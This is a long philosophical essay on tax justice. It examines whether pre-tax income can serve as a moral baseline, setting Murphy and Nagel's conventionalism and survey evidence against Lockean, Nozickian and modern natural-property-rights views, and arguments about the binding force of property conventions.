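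The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the benefit principle supported a flat tax, because people with more resources gain proportionately more from the state. Fried points out that hardly any supporters of flat taxes want a truly flat one, since they exempt the income people need for basic necessities. One well-known American proposal exempted the first $25,500 for a family of four and taxed the rest at 19%. A family earning $51,000 would pay 9.5% of its income, and one earning $255,000 about 17%. Anyone who exempts the poor because they are poor has accepted some redistribution, and Fried asks what principle justifies stopping there. She concludes, much as Murphy and Nagel do, that tax rates are only a means of carrying out earlier moral commitments about what government is for, and are not fair or unfair in themselves.

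*Equal sacrifice* is the idea that a tax should cost everyone the same amount of welfare. If *u*(*y*) is the welfare a person gets from an income of *y*, and *t* is the tax, then the loss

*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y* − *t*)

should be equal for all taxpayers. What this implies depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount, everyone should pay the same percentage. If extra money loses its value faster, as it does when *u*(*y*) = −1/*y*, the percentage rises with income. On that formula, a tax that takes 10% from someone with 20,000 should take 50% from someone with 180,000.

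The problem is again the starting point *y*. In the payroll example, the worker's sacrifice under the logarithmic formula is 0.36 when she pays the tax herself, 0.13 when she and her employer split it, and zero when he pays it all, though she takes home 70 in every case. The formula only measures the gap between her take-home pay and the pre-tax figure on her payslip. That gap is a real sacrifice only if she was entitled to the pre-tax amount.

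Vertical equity, horizontal equity and equal sacrifice also leave out what the government does with the money, a fault that Murphy and Nagel call myopia. Suppose one person earns 20 and another earns 100. A flat tax of 25% collects 30, and if the government returns this in equal grants, the two end up with 30 and 90. A steeply progressive tax might instead collect all 30 from the higher earner, and the government might spend it on a yacht harbor worth 30 to that person and nothing to the other. Both would then end up where they started. Anyone who looked only at the tax rates would conclude that the progressive tax was more egalitarian.

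### Everyday libertarianism

Murphy and Nagel trace the appeal of the pre-tax baseline to *everyday libertarianism*, the unexamined belief that people's pre-tax income is morally their own. Most people who hold this belief are not libertarians. A strict libertarian would abolish state schools and public pensions, while most voters want to keep them. Yet many of these voters think the government takes their money when it taxes them and gives it back when it cuts taxes. George W. Bush appealed to this feeling in 2000 when he told voters that the budget surplus was the people's money, not the government's.

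People easily come to believe that they own their pre-tax income. They legally own their take-home pay and may spend it without explaining themselves to anybody, so they come to feel the same way about their gross pay, though they never had the full amount to spend. The idea that pay is a reward for effort reinforces this belief. According to an abstract of *Author's response to the commentators*, Murphy (2005) answers that market incomes also reflect luck and inherited capital.

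Murphy and Nagel offered no survey of how common the belief is. Weinzierl (2016), in *Popular Acceptance of Inequality due to Brute Luck*, tested something close to it. Nearly 2,500 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, considered two people who could invest together in a project costing $18,000. By luck, Person A would receive $60,000 and Person B $30,000. Respondents decided how much each should contribute, and could make A pay more than the whole cost so that B received a transfer. The scenario didn't mention tax or government. Neither person made any effort, so A didn't deserve more than B and redistribution couldn't discourage anyone from working.

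| What A pays | What B pays | A ends up with | B ends up with | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | receives $6,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | just over 24% |
| $18,000 | nothing | $42,000 | $30,000 | the most common answer |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 | 18% |

These shares exclude the 197 people who made A pay less than B or more than $24,000. Economists who model the best possible tax usually assume that an extra dollar does more good to a poorer person, which here implies leaving A and B with equal amounts. More than three quarters of respondents redistributed less than that. Political views made little difference. On average, left-leaning respondents made A pay $17,126 and right-leaning respondents made A pay $16,392. Respondents also thought other Americans were less egalitarian than they were, and only 14% expected the typical American to equalize the final amounts.

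Weinzierl then offered respondents two reasons for their choice. One was the economists' assumption about extra dollars. The other was a version of the benefit principle, under which people owe tax according to how much the state has improved their economic opportunities. Between 62% and 79% preferred the benefit principle, depending on the version of the survey, and those who had resisted equalizing were the most likely to prefer it. Nearly two thirds agreed at least partly with both reasons.

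Weinzierl concludes that a large part of the American public sees pre-tax income as at least partly deserved unless someone shows otherwise. This fits everyday libertarianism well, but respondents may have given the most common answer simply because they dislike ordering one stranger to hand cash to another. The sample was also unrepresentative, with about twice as many respondents leaning left as right. Anyone who accepts the benefit principle also concedes that the state helped to produce the income, which is much of what Murphy and Nagel wanted to establish. The journal version of the study, *Popular acceptance of inequality due to innate brute luck* (2017), reports the same two tendencies and stresses that the scenarios were stylized and hypothetical.

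In later survey experiments, where money came from affected how people judged it. Americans dividing payments between pairs of strangers evened them out much more when the starting amounts came from a random draw than when they reflected effort. Respondents in another experiment judged inherited wealth less deserved than wealth from starting or managing a business, yet were no keener to tax heirs than managers. Hardly anyone seems to treat pre-tax income as untouchable, then, but most people give it some weight. Surveys can't show whether they are right to do so. Weinzierl avoids this question by stipulating that A receives $60,000, but in a real economy the law would already have helped to determine that figure.

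### Two claims on one page

In *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* (2005), the philosopher Andrei Marmor accepts Murphy and Nagel's conclusion about taxes but rejects part of their argument for it. He separates two claims that they make in consecutive paragraphs and treat as a single conviction. The *convention claim* is that "there are no property rights antecedent to the tax structure", because laws and conventions create property and the tax system is part of those laws. The *fairness claim* is that people do have a right to their income, but that this right has clear moral force only if the system in which they earned that income, taxes included, is fair. Marmor argues that the fairness claim is true and that the convention claim is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it.

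The convention claim amounts to denying that property is a natural right, and Marmor distinguishes two things this could mean. In Locke's sense, a natural right is one that people could acquire in a state of nature. Locke thought any government would have to respect such rights. Marmor replies that this doesn't follow, since people in a state of nature might have the right to punish anyone who wrongs them, but lose it once there are courts. Marmor accepts that the state must still protect the interest behind the right, but it might do so without upholding individual ownership, just as it protects people from crime without letting victims punish offenders.

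A natural right could also be one that people have because they are human, like the right not to be tortured. A state would have to respect such a right. Hegel argued along these lines that people need some property to develop as free persons. But his argument supports only a right to own something. It doesn't determine how much people may own, how they may acquire or lose it, or what rate of tax they should pay, so Murphy and Nagel could accept it without changing their argument about tax.

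The natural right to property that Locke described need not survive the founding of a state, and the one Hegel described is too abstract to protect a particular income. Marmor concludes that Murphy and Nagel had nothing to gain by denying that either right exists.

Marmor's example of punishment is a rather favorable one for his argument, because people who give up private revenge get protection from the courts in return, usually better than they could provide themselves. A taxpayer whose money goes to a stranger may get nothing back. Marmor shows that a natural right to property could lapse when a state begins, which is enough to invalidate Locke's inference, but he acknowledges that he hasn't shown that it does lapse.

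### What a person's labor is worth

Marmor thinks the serious challenge comes from a different part of Locke's theory, the idea that people have a natural right to the fruits of their labor because they own themselves. He finds the literal version of this idea almost too silly to discuss, since I don't come to own your head by rubbing it. Its defenders must mean that workers are entitled to the value their work adds.

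Libertarians usually say that the value an hour's work adds is whatever the work would fetch in an ideally free market. Marmor points out that this makes moral sense only if prices in such a market are automatically fair, and he sees little reason to assume that they are. The libertarian also has to hold that every other way of pricing labor is unfair. Karl Marx accepted the same principle about the fruits of labor but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it wrong for some people to own the factories that others have to work in, so in his view an employer who pays the market price for labor is already stealing from the worker.

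The moral worth of a worker's labor therefore depends on whether the rules of bargaining and pricing are fair, and those rules belong to the whole economic system. Marmor thus reaches the fairness claim without addressing whether property is natural. He even thinks the claim presupposes that people have a right to the value they add. They have a right to a fair assessment of that value, which nobody can make from the wage alone.

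Murphy and Nagel could reply that they need the convention claim after all, because if property consists of legal rules, and those rules must include taxes, then nobody can have a property right to income before tax. Marmor gives two answers. The first is that a libertarian could treat the right to one's earnings as a more basic moral claim to the fruits of one's labor rather than as a property right. That claim would survive even if property were entirely artificial.

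The second point is that property rules needn't include taxes. Marmor imagines a state that pays for its courts and police with revenue from oil or diamonds. It could have a full system of private property and never tax anyone. Few countries could do this, and it might not be fair or efficient, but it is possible, so the link between property and taxation is a matter of circumstance. Some Gulf monarchies come fairly close, since they charge no income tax on wages.

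The oil state is a good counterexample to "no government without taxes" and therefore to the claim that full entitlement to pre-tax income is *logically* impossible. It is a much weaker objection to the premise about legal choices. The state can live on oil only if it owns the oil, which depends on property law. In the United States a private landowner often owns the oil under his land, while in most countries the government does. A landowner in Marmor's state pays no tax but may still be far poorer than he would have been under American law. He could ask whether the rule is fair, but his income couldn't settle the question, because the rule helped determine it.

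### The version that survives

Murphy restated the position in *Taxes, Property, Justice* (2005). He starts from the claim that the distribution of pre-tax income has no moral significance, and argues that justice in taxation is not an independent issue. A tax is just if it belongs to a just set of economic and legal institutions, and the justice of those institutions depends on how well they secure values such as liberty, welfare, opportunity and personal responsibility. In a later essay for Boston Review, written when economists were attacking American taxes as unfair, he again argued that arguing about taxes alone won't produce a just society.

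Most of this is the fairness claim, but Murphy doesn't seem to have given up the convention claim. *Book symposium*, another restatement from 2005, still argues that pre-tax income is the product of a legal apparatus that needs taxes, so people cannot have a natural right to the whole of it, again according to an abstract. The oil state is one answer to that argument. Another is that a libertarian who accepts taxes for courts and police can agree that nobody has a right to *the whole* of their pre-tax income and still use it as the baseline, as the friends on the boat did.

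The fairness claim is the stronger part of the book because it doesn't depend on a theory of where property comes from. Someone can believe that people own things in a state of nature and still accept that a salary in a modern economy reflects patent law, company law and the central bank's decisions, and is a poor measure of what its recipient is morally owed. Tonkin (2025) defends this position in *The Baseline Problem in Tax Analysis*. He argues that descriptions of income as "pre-tax" depend heavily on institutions that could have been different, and that accepting this doesn't require thinking property rights are thoroughly conventional. He also thinks the criticism is compatible with a strong commitment to economic liberty.

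The fairness claim rules out the argument that people own their pre-tax income simply because it is their pre-tax income, and that taxing it therefore needs a special justification. It does not rule out the libertarian argument that the fairest system is one with free markets, firm property rights and very low taxes. If that argument succeeds, people are morally entitled to roughly what they would earn under such a system. But libertarians have to make the case for the system first, and people could earn more or less under it than they do now. For example, an ideal free market might have no patents, in which case the owner of a drug patent might be entitled to less than they currently earn.

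If income creates a clear moral entitlement only under a fair system, and hardly any real system is fair, then hardly anyone has a clear moral entitlement even to take-home pay. Yet a low-paid cleaner in a badly unjust country surely has some moral complaint against a thief who empties her purse. Murphy and Nagel wrote that a fair system is necessary for "clear" entitlement, which allows for weaker claims, but their argument leaves the basis of those claims unexplained. One possibility, which Wendt (2023) defends in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, is that property conventions partly fix people's moral entitlements even when the conventions ought to be reformed.

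### Rights to income under a fair system

Murphy and Nagel deny in their conclusion that everything belongs to the government, though critics have often read the book as arguing this. They write that the state does not own its citizens and that citizens do not collectively own each other. *Property Wrongs* (2003), a hostile review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the book's politics as only slightly gentler than the despotism of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that a subject's property rights hold against other subjects but not against the sovereign. Hobbes's sovereign cannot treat a subject unjustly by taking his land, but Murphy and Nagel think a government acts unjustly whenever its property and tax laws make up an unfair system.

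They also think that people living under a fair system have real rights to their income. If a fair legal system leaves a worker 70 out of 100 in pre-tax pay, the 70 is morally hers, and an official who pockets some of it wrongs her as a burglar would. But the fact that the other 30 appears on her payslip does not entitle her to it.

Murphy and Nagel's argument doesn't imply any particular tax rate. Murphy expected people to disagree about how much weight to give liberty, welfare and responsibility, and said that his position leaves open views "from left to right" and the rate structure of the best tax. Someone who cares most about personal responsibility might want a small state that takes 15 of a worker's 100, while someone who cares most about opportunity might want excellent public schools and a tax of 45. Neither can justify their view by citing the worker's pre-tax income, whether they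 say she owns it or the government gave it to her. If the fairest system would have left her with 85, a government that leaves her 70 has wronged her, and her complaint doesn't depend on her having owned the 100.

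## Natural property rights as a rival baseline

Someone who still wants to measure taxes from pre-tax income can argue that people own things whether or not any law recognizes their ownership. On this view, property law partly records claims that no legislature created, and a tax could take something that already belonged to the taxpayer.

The best evidence for this view comes from cases where no law applies. In *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?*, Michael Huemer (2017) imagines an explorer who finds a hermit's hut in a wilderness outside any government's jurisdiction. The explorer spends the night there, eats food the hermit has grown, and paints the hut lime green, all for fun and over the hermit's protests. This seems plainly wrong. Huemer chose fairly harmless acts so that a general rule against harming people could not explain why they seem wrong.

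A conventionalist might reply that the explorer has interfered with the hermit's life rather than his property. Perhaps people have a right to keep using the things around them undisturbed. That is less than ownership, since it wouldn't let the hermit sell the hut, leave it to a nephew, or keep travelers out for ten years while he lived elsewhere. But Huemer claims only that some elementary form of property exists without law. This is hard to deny, though it is much less clear that such a right extends to a salary.

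### Locke's acorns

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) contains the classic account of how such ownership begins. Locke believed that God had given the earth to everyone in common, so he had to explain how one person could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent. He answered that people own themselves and therefore their labor. A man who gathers acorns in the woods mixes his labor with them, and because that labor is his, the acorns become his too. Locke thought that if gathering the acorns didn't make them the man's, nothing he did later could, whether bringing them home, boiling them, eating them or digesting them. He added that if the man had needed everybody's permission first, he would have starved even though there was plenty to eat.

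Locke set two limits on what people may take. They may not take more than they can use before it spoils, and they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition now known as the Lockean proviso. He thought early farmers left plenty for others, as a man does when he drinks from a river. He even thought they helped everyone else. By his estimate, ten cultivated acres yield at least as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who encloses ten in effect gives ninety back to mankind. Money then let people get around the limit on spoilage. Gold doesn't rot, so a farmer can sell his surplus and keep far more land than his family needs. Locke inferred that people who accept money have tacitly agreed to unequal holdings.

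Nozick doubted that mixing labor with a thing is enough to make the whole thing one's own. If I pour my can of tomato juice into the sea, he asked, do I come to own the sea, or have I just wasted my juice? *Private Property and Tax Policy in a Libertarian World* (Duff 2005) notes that Nozick also suggested a laborer's claim might reasonably cover only the value he adds. Locke estimated that labor accounts for nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, so on this view a farmer with a crop worth 100 could claim 90. His labor would give him no special claim to the other 10, which would come from nature.

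Once land is scarce, whoever encloses the last free field leaves nothing for anyone else, so he breaks the proviso and cannot own the field. But then the person before him took the last field that anyone could rightfully own, and so broke the proviso too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the first farmer. Nozick avoided this result by weakening the proviso. In his version, enclosing land must not leave others worse off overall, and losing the chance to enclose land oneself doesn't count. Duff quotes Nozick's admission that the standard of comparison is so low that the question of a breach arises only "in the case of catastrophe".

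By that standard, a landless worker has no complaint as long as she is better off than she would be if nobody owned land. One might think that a taxpayer then has no complaint as long as he is better off than he would be with no government. Nozick would answer that the land was unowned when somebody took it, whereas the taxpayer already owns his income. This answer assumes that the taxpayer owns his pre-tax income, which is the point in dispute.

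Locke's views also give opponents of taxation less support than they tend to assume. He wrote that a government cannot take people's property without their consent, but he counted the consent of a majority, or of its representatives, as consent. He thought that people in desperate need have a right to others' surplus. He wrote that under governments "the Laws regulate the right of property", and some scholars read him as holding that property becomes conventional once a state exists.

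### Three modern versions

Recent defenders of natural property rights rely less on labor. Mack (2010), in *The Natural Right of Property*, holds that nobody is born owning things, but that everyone has a right not to be prevented from making things their own or from controlling those things afterward. To show why control matters, he imagines a trickster who lets people acquire objects and then sprays the objects with a coating that makes them uncontrollable. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012), Mack traces this right to a more basic claim to live as one chooses.

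On Mack's account, people acquire particular things by following the rules of a shared practice, and no act, such as mixing one's labor with a thing, creates ownership by its very nature. Their natural right includes a right that others follow those rules too. The practice has to be justifiable, and it isn't if people could set up another that would serve its purpose significantly better. So convention helps decide which field is mine, but not whether people should be able to own fields. A 100% tax would resemble the trickster's coating, but it is far from obvious that a 30% tax would, since taxpayers can do as they like with the rest.

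Dan Moller thinks that Locke misunderstood his own theory and should have listed the things that can strengthen a person's claim to control something. In a summary of his book *Governing Least* for Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2019), he argues that labor is only one of many, and perhaps not a very important one. Others include creating the thing, discovering it, having it first, and receiving it from its previous owner. Lister's review, also titled *Governing Least*, recounts Moller's example of Emily, who picks up a pretty shell on a beach covered with them. She has hardly worked for it, yet she has a stronger claim to it than another person, Mark. The book also gives cases in which morality and law conflict. If a dictator decrees that he owns everything and everyone in the country, it doesn't follow that he does.

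Moller also thinks that philosophers have spent too long on land. In *Property and the Creation of Value* (2015), he argued that theories about acquiring natural resources don't fit most developed economies, and that wealth from services is harder to justify redistributing. A piano teacher who charges 50 for a lesson hasn't taken any natural resources, so it is hard to see who could complain that she left too little for others. This seems right about the lesson, but her pupils can afford 50 because of what they already have, and if that came from rents or patents, her fee partly depends on the rules for rents and patents.

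Huemer holds what he calls the moderate view, that some broad features of property are natural and law or custom has to settle the rest. He thinks an income tax falls on the natural part, because it takes a share of everyone's income regardless of how they got it.

### Is taxation theft?

The economist Murray Rothbard called taxation theft "purely and simply". Wendt reconstructs the argument as saying that taxation is wrong because theft is wrong and taxation is morally on a par with it. He rejects both premises, because stealing can be permissible in an emergency and because taxes, unlike burglaries, are public and predictable. Feser, in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* (2000), observed that the claim that taxation as such is unjust is more prominent in popular libertarian rhetoric than in the work of libertarian philosophers.

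The version worth answering is weaker. Slightly adapted from Wendt, it goes like this:

1. People are morally entitled to their pre-tax income.
2. A tax takes part of that income without their consent, so it infringes their entitlement.
3. Infringing an entitlement is wrong unless something important enough justifies it.
4. Nothing important enough justifies some taxes.
5. So those taxes are wrong.

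Huemer holds roughly this view. He still speaks of theft but thinks it can be justified. A somewhat better use for the money is not enough to justify it, so if he is right, governments cannot defend redistribution merely by showing that the recipients would enjoy the money more. Moller sets a high threshold for justification, which allows taxes for public safety and emergency health care but not for education or pensions. Like Thomson, he thinks people who justifiably infringe a right still owe the owner something.

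One common defense of taxation is that it pays for services everyone uses. If a bookseller charges 30 for a book and gives 10 of it to a malaria charity, the customer can't demand the 10 back, and perhaps taxpayers can't object to what the state does with its fees either. Huemer replies, much as Fried did to the benefit principle, that taxpayers can't refuse to buy. He compares the state to a woman who hotwires a stranger's car to get a patient to the hospital and then drives it around the mountains for fun. The emergency excuses only the first trip. Similarly, a need for courts might excuse the taxes that pay for courts without excusing any others.

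Another defense of taxation is that without taxes there would be hardly any income to tax. Huemer responds with the example of an extortionist who keeps forcing a woman to buy yarn. She knits it into sweaters, sells them at a profit, and ends up richer than if he had left her alone, but Huemer argues that he is still violating her rights.

The yarn case shows that making someone richer doesn't entitle you to their money. But it is convincing because we take for granted that the knitter owned her money when the extortionist arrived. Huemer says taxpayers own their income because they mostly acquired it in legitimate ways, and Murphy and Nagel would ask which rules made those ways legitimate. Lister similarly objects to Moller that shifting a burden onto someone is unfair only if the burden was in the right place to begin with. Lister accepts that people have some moral claims to things before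 there is any law. He thinks they also have claims against other people's control of things, so paying toward everyone's education might be a condition of owning property justly. In that case, a school tax wouldn't infringe anyone's rights.

The argument therefore depends on its first premise, and natural rights would have to be definite and extensive enough to support it.

### Oil, lasers and airplanes

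Natural rights are often too vague to determine what someone owns. In an example Huemer borrows from the economist David Friedman, firing a powerful laser at a neighbor's house violates his rights, but switching on a lamp he can see from his window does not. The two acts differ physically only in the number and energy of the photons, and it isn't plausible that morality alone fixes the point at which they become a trespass. Huemer also thinks he could forbid an airline to fly 500 feet above his home but not 20,000 feet above it, and that only law or custom can set the limit between those heights.

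Wendt sorts such gaps into three kinds. Without conventions, it can be unclear what a person owns, such as how far down a landowner's claim to oil extends; what owners may do, such as how much smoke a factory may emit; and how people acquire or lose property, including when a claim to redress for an old injustice expires. Locke saw part of the problem, since he listed the lack of a settled, known law among the defects of life without government. But he blamed people's bias and ignorance and thought the natural law itself was plain.

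Huemer replies that a right can be clear in central cases even if its boundaries are vague. If he took 10% of his neighbors' incomes by threatening to kidnap them, he would clearly be violating their rights, however uncertain property rights in airspace are. Murphy and Nagel can agree that this is theft, because a fair set of laws would give him no claim to his neighbors' incomes. But the example doesn't show whether a legislature that writes the rules under which people earn their incomes is also stealing when it taxes them.

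The unclear cases can also involve most of the money. Suppose a farmer earns 20 a year from crops, and a company will pay 980 a year for oil deep under his land. If morality doesn't settle whether the oil is his, a law that gives it all to the public takes nothing from him. A law that gives him the oil and taxes the proceeds at 90% leaves him 98 a year better off than the first law would, so it is hard to see how it could wrong him. Yet the tax takes 882 a year from him if we measure from his pre-tax income. Huemer's reply is more convincing for the 20 he earns by farming.

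### Assets with no natural form

Defenders of natural rights have more trouble justifying company shares, patents and bank deposits than oil, because these depend so heavily on law. They can partly explain shares and deposits as promises, since people could pool their money and lend to each other without a state. But promises bind only those who make them, so they can't explain why shareholders are shielded from claims by strangers their company injures. The labor argument gives little support to patents. An inventor who works out the same device independently has also labored, yet a patent lets the first inventor stop her from using it.

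These doubts also apply to ordinary wages. Huemer argues that markets tend to pay workers their marginal product, the amount their work adds to what the firm takes in, and that nobody can reasonably ask for more. In his example, a company earns $1,050,000 a year with Sam and $1,000,000 without him. If Sam costs it $60,000, his colleagues would be better off expelling him and sharing the extra $10,000.

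This is a good argument about how the people in a company should treat each other, given what the company earns. But suppose Sam makes a patented drug, the patent expires, and the price falls by 80%. If the company sells as much as before, the same work adds only $10,000, though Sam is no less skilled or hardworking. His marginal product was $50,000 only under a particular patent law, so we can't use it to determine what he is entitled to independently of the law. Huemer also argues that workers who have accepted a wage have no further claim on the product, just as someone who sells a painting can't claim a share when the buyer resells it. That may be true, but it settles only what the parties owe each other and doesn't answer Hale's point that property law shapes the bargain.

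Moller confronts this problem more directly than most, since he describes modern wealth as "mostly numbers in a database" and still asks whether it is all right to take it. His list of reasons for thinking that one person has a stronger claim than another does apply to such wealth, because people can create value with a keyboard, but it provides no way to turn those reasons into a sum of money. Mack's theory handles this problem best, because a justifiable practice can include rules for shares and deposits. But the practice might include tax rules as well. An opponent of taxes would then have to show that a practice with lower taxes would do significantly better, which is close to the argument about fair systems that Murphy and Nagel wanted people to have.

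### Titles with a bad history

On Nozick's theory, whether people are entitled to what they hold depends on its history. Nobody can pass on a better title than they have, so one theft can invalidate the title of every later holder. If each transfer of a piece of land had a 1% chance of being unjust, to take an invented figure, the chance that 100 transfers were all just would be about 37% (0.99^100). Real histories include conquest and slavery, which affected whole continents at once. Moller concedes that past misappropriation seems to suggest that libertarians should, "if anything, favor massive redistribution".

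Nozick relied on his principle of rectification to deal with this. Ideally, people would work out what would have happened without the injustice and move holdings toward that result. Nobody can do this for wrongs that are centuries old, because the victims are dead and many of their descendants would never have been born if history had gone differently. So in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* Nozick considered a rough substitute. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the worst-off group in a society is the most likely to include people owed compensation for the most serious injustices, then the society might approximate rectification by making that group as well off as possible. This rule is very close to a principle of John Rawls's that Nozick criticized at length in the same book.

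Nozick allowed that this particular rule might be implausible, but he thought each society should look for one that suited its own history. He accepted that past injustices might require a more extensive state for a time. He also wrote that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that rectification couldn't justify it. These concessions are consistent with a theory of just titles, since actual titles may be unjust. But they give up the claim that present holdings are the baseline. Anyone who cites Nozick to show that people hold their wealth legitimately has to show that its history was just or that somebody has since rectified the injustices, and nobody has tried to show this for most large fortunes.

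Moller has a different reply. According to Lister, he accepts that people may owe restitution for a particular stolen painting or piece of land long after the theft. He also thinks the American government owes reparations to African Americans for discriminatory housing and lending policies in the twentieth century. But he doubts that claims to money last for centuries, because wars interrupt inheritance, and immigration and population growth dilute it. Above all, he thinks today's wealth comes mainly from present social and economic conditions rather than from wealth in the distant past.

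That is a plausible account of modern growth, and it weakens the case for massive reparations. But current laws are among those present conditions, so Moller's reply makes existing fortunes look less like stolen goods and more like the product of institutions, as Murphy and Nagel describe them. The reply also works badly for land, because a field stolen in 1800 still exists.

### Bodies, speech and occupations

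The libertarian David Gordon, in The Mises Review's *Property* (2002), accused the conventionalists Murphy and Nagel of confusing legal rights with moral ones. He imagined a government that bans the advocacy of libertarian property rights and tells protesters that free speech is a legal category, so they have no liberty of speech beyond what the law grants. He thought Murphy and Nagel would surely reject this reasoning, so they shouldn't apply it to property.

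The philosopher John Tomasi developed the point in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), arguing that if property can't be a standard for judging taxes because laws define it, then bodily integrity can't be a standard for judging assaults by the state, because laws define that too. He accused liberals of a double standard for protecting speech and conscience strongly but economic rights weakly. He argued that they should either protect both strongly or admit that they have no firm rights at all.

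One reply is to accept the parallel, since the law does partly set the scope of every right. People breathe on each other in elevators without violating anyone's bodily integrity, free speech doesn't include falsely shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, and freedom of occupation doesn't let an untrained person practice surgery. Liberals who accept this can still condemn Gordon's censors, because they can call a system that bans political argument unfair.

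This reply works for the details of rights but is dangerous for their core. If people have rights over their bodies only because the best overall system grants them, slavery would be wrong only because a better system was available. Huemer similarly argues that although the law in the southern states before the Civil War recognized human beings as property, people who helped slaves escape didn't violate any moral right of the owners.

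Murphy and Nagel would do better to say that some claims over one's body and speech precede the law, as Nagel had argued in earlier work on rights, and that claims to an income are different because rules are needed to settle which part of a company's revenue belongs to whom. People know which arm is theirs without a legislature. This gives a reason for treating the two kinds of claim differently, so doing so isn't a double standard. But the same reasoning allows for some natural property in simple things, since a hermit also knows which hut is his without a legislature.

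### The state's first revenue

The review in Reason raised a puzzle about how a state could begin. If nobody owns anything until a state with a tax system creates property, the state also owns nothing at first, so what entitles it to the money it needs to get started?

Suppose the first tax collector in a valley takes a tenth of the harvest to pay for a judge. If the farmers don't yet own the harvest, he isn't stealing it. He still needs a justification, since he might leave people hungry, but the benefits of having a judge can provide one, even if he didn't own the grain beforehand. This is a strict conventionalist's best answer, and it sounds callous because most of us think farmers have some claim to what they have grown. What Murphy and Nagel say about fairness allows a gentler answer. The farmers did have a claim, but it never entitled them to keep everything regardless of their neighbors'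 needs, and a fair system may replace it with a more definite one.

The puzzle is at least as hard for believers in natural rights. If each farmer fully owns his grain, the collector needs every farmer's consent, and probably no state has ever had that. Huemer accepts this and thinks even a tax for police and courts violates property rights, which leaves libertarians with three options. They can reject the state, fund it voluntarily, for example through user fees, or argue that the violation is justified because it prevents something much worse. Libertarians who take the third option justify the state's first revenue by the good it will do, much as the conventionalist does, but they still hold that the state has infringed the farmers' rights.

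### Gordon's charge of a concession

Gordon argued that Murphy and Nagel concede a moral limit on taxation when they express sympathy for Hegel's idea that individuals need some private property to express their personalities. If individuals need that property, he reasoned, a government may not tax it away, so it can't be a matter of logic that nobody has full control of any pre-tax income.

He is right that there is a limit and that it fits badly with the claim that property is purely a legal convention. But the limit applies to what people end up with. Suppose a person needs property worth 20 to live independently. A government that leaves her with 10 then wrongs her, whether she earned 12 or 1,000. If she earned 1,000, the limit permits a tax of 980, though other considerations of fairness may not. If she earned nothing, it seems to require the government to give her 20, which somebody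 else will have to pay for. Marmor's point about Hegel applies here too, since a right to own something doesn't determine how much tax we should pay. Murphy and Nagel answer that such concerns belong in an argument about which system of property gives due weight to freedom and responsibility.

Gordon's review also contains a better example of a limit on taxation. Some economists have considered taxing people on what they could earn instead of what they do earn. Under such a tax, someone who gave up a multimillion-dollar business career to become a Trappist monk might owe as much as before. Murphy and Nagel reject the idea as too radical an interference with autonomy. Gordon thinks the real problem is that the tax forces people to work, and he complains that Murphy and Nagel won't say so because it would bring them too close to Nozick's comparison of income tax with forced labor. But an income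 tax lets the monk remain a monk and pay nothing. A tax on his potential earnings could force him back to business, and he can object to that without claiming to own a salary he no longer earns.

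## Why an existing convention can still bind

A taxpayer who no longer believes in natural rights can still object to a tax. People can invent a rule and then be wrong to break it, so property could be entirely conventional and still limit what a government may do to owners.

Verbeek (2024) argues in *Isolationism, instrumentalism and fiscal policy* that a convention can still bind, using traffic as an example. Americans drive on the right only by convention, but that doesn't mean an American may drive on the left. A rule's origin in convention doesn't settle how much it matters now. He adds that if ordinary people attach moral weight to pre-tax income when they judge taxes, that could make it a natural starting point.

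Traffic also shows that this may prove little about legislation. Swedes drove on the left until September 3, 1967, when their government moved everyone to the right. A driver who switched a day early would have wronged the people he endangered, but the government, which had given years of notice, wronged nobody by changing the side. So a convention can bind everyone who lives under it without binding the legislature that amends it, and someone who objects to a new tax has to show that property conventions constrain legislatures as well as thieves. Swedish bus companies did have to refit thousands of buses with doors on the other side, and one could fairly ask who should have paid for that.

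Verbeek takes another argument from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, that a person can fully own a thing and still owe something out of it. A woman who buys a house with a mortgage owns the house, even though she must pay the bank every month and will lose it if she stops. In the same way, pre-tax income could belong to the earner and carry a duty to pay tax. Libertarians assume this is impossible when they infer that taxing income is theft because people own it. Murphy and Nagel make the same assumption when they infer that people don't own the part of their income that the state has a claim to.

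This is right about the word "own", but it barely helps the taxpayer's case. A homeowner can't complain that her monthly mortgage payment is theft, because she took on the debt along with the house. If income comes with a similar duty to pay tax, the earner can complain only that the tax is too high, and she needs some standard other than ownership to show that.

### What gives a convention moral authority

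Murphy and Nagel did not explain why a cleaner in a badly unjust country has a moral complaint against a thief who empties her purse. Wendt's explanation starts from what property conventions are for. Clear and well-enforced rules let markets produce the wealth people need to live better. They also let people run their own lives, because someone with secure control over a room and some savings doesn't have to ask permission for everything she does. Neither benefit depends on how anyone first came to own property.

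Wendt argues that because the conventions serve these purposes, they partly determine what people are morally entitled to, as well as what they legally own. Tax laws are among these conventions, so he agrees with Murphy and Nagel that a tax does not in itself infringe anyone's moral entitlements.

It isn't obvious that a useful practice can create duties. A choir may benefit a neighborhood without every resident having a duty to pay its subscription. Wendt responds to this problem by arguing that people have a natural right to acquire property under whatever conventions are in force, though not a natural right to any particular thing. They have this right because they have a basic interest in living independently and need such conventions to do so. This is close to Mack's view that people have a natural right to take part in a practice of ownership, but Wendt uses it to defend much of what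 conventionalists believe. He also thinks that useful conventions create legitimate expectations, which have moral force of their own.

Many actual property systems are unjust, so Wendt distinguishes two ways of assessing a convention. It is *justifiable* if it is good enough given the feasible alternatives, and *useful overall* if it does more good than harm. Suppose having no rules scores 0, a society's present rules score 40, and a reform the government could easily carry out scores 90. The present rules are useful overall but might well be unjustifiable, because the reform would be so much better. If they are unjustifiable, politicians have a duty to reform them, but Wendt holds that the rules still determine people's moral entitlements until they do. So the thief wrongs the cleaner, and stealing from her overpaid employer would wrong the employer too.

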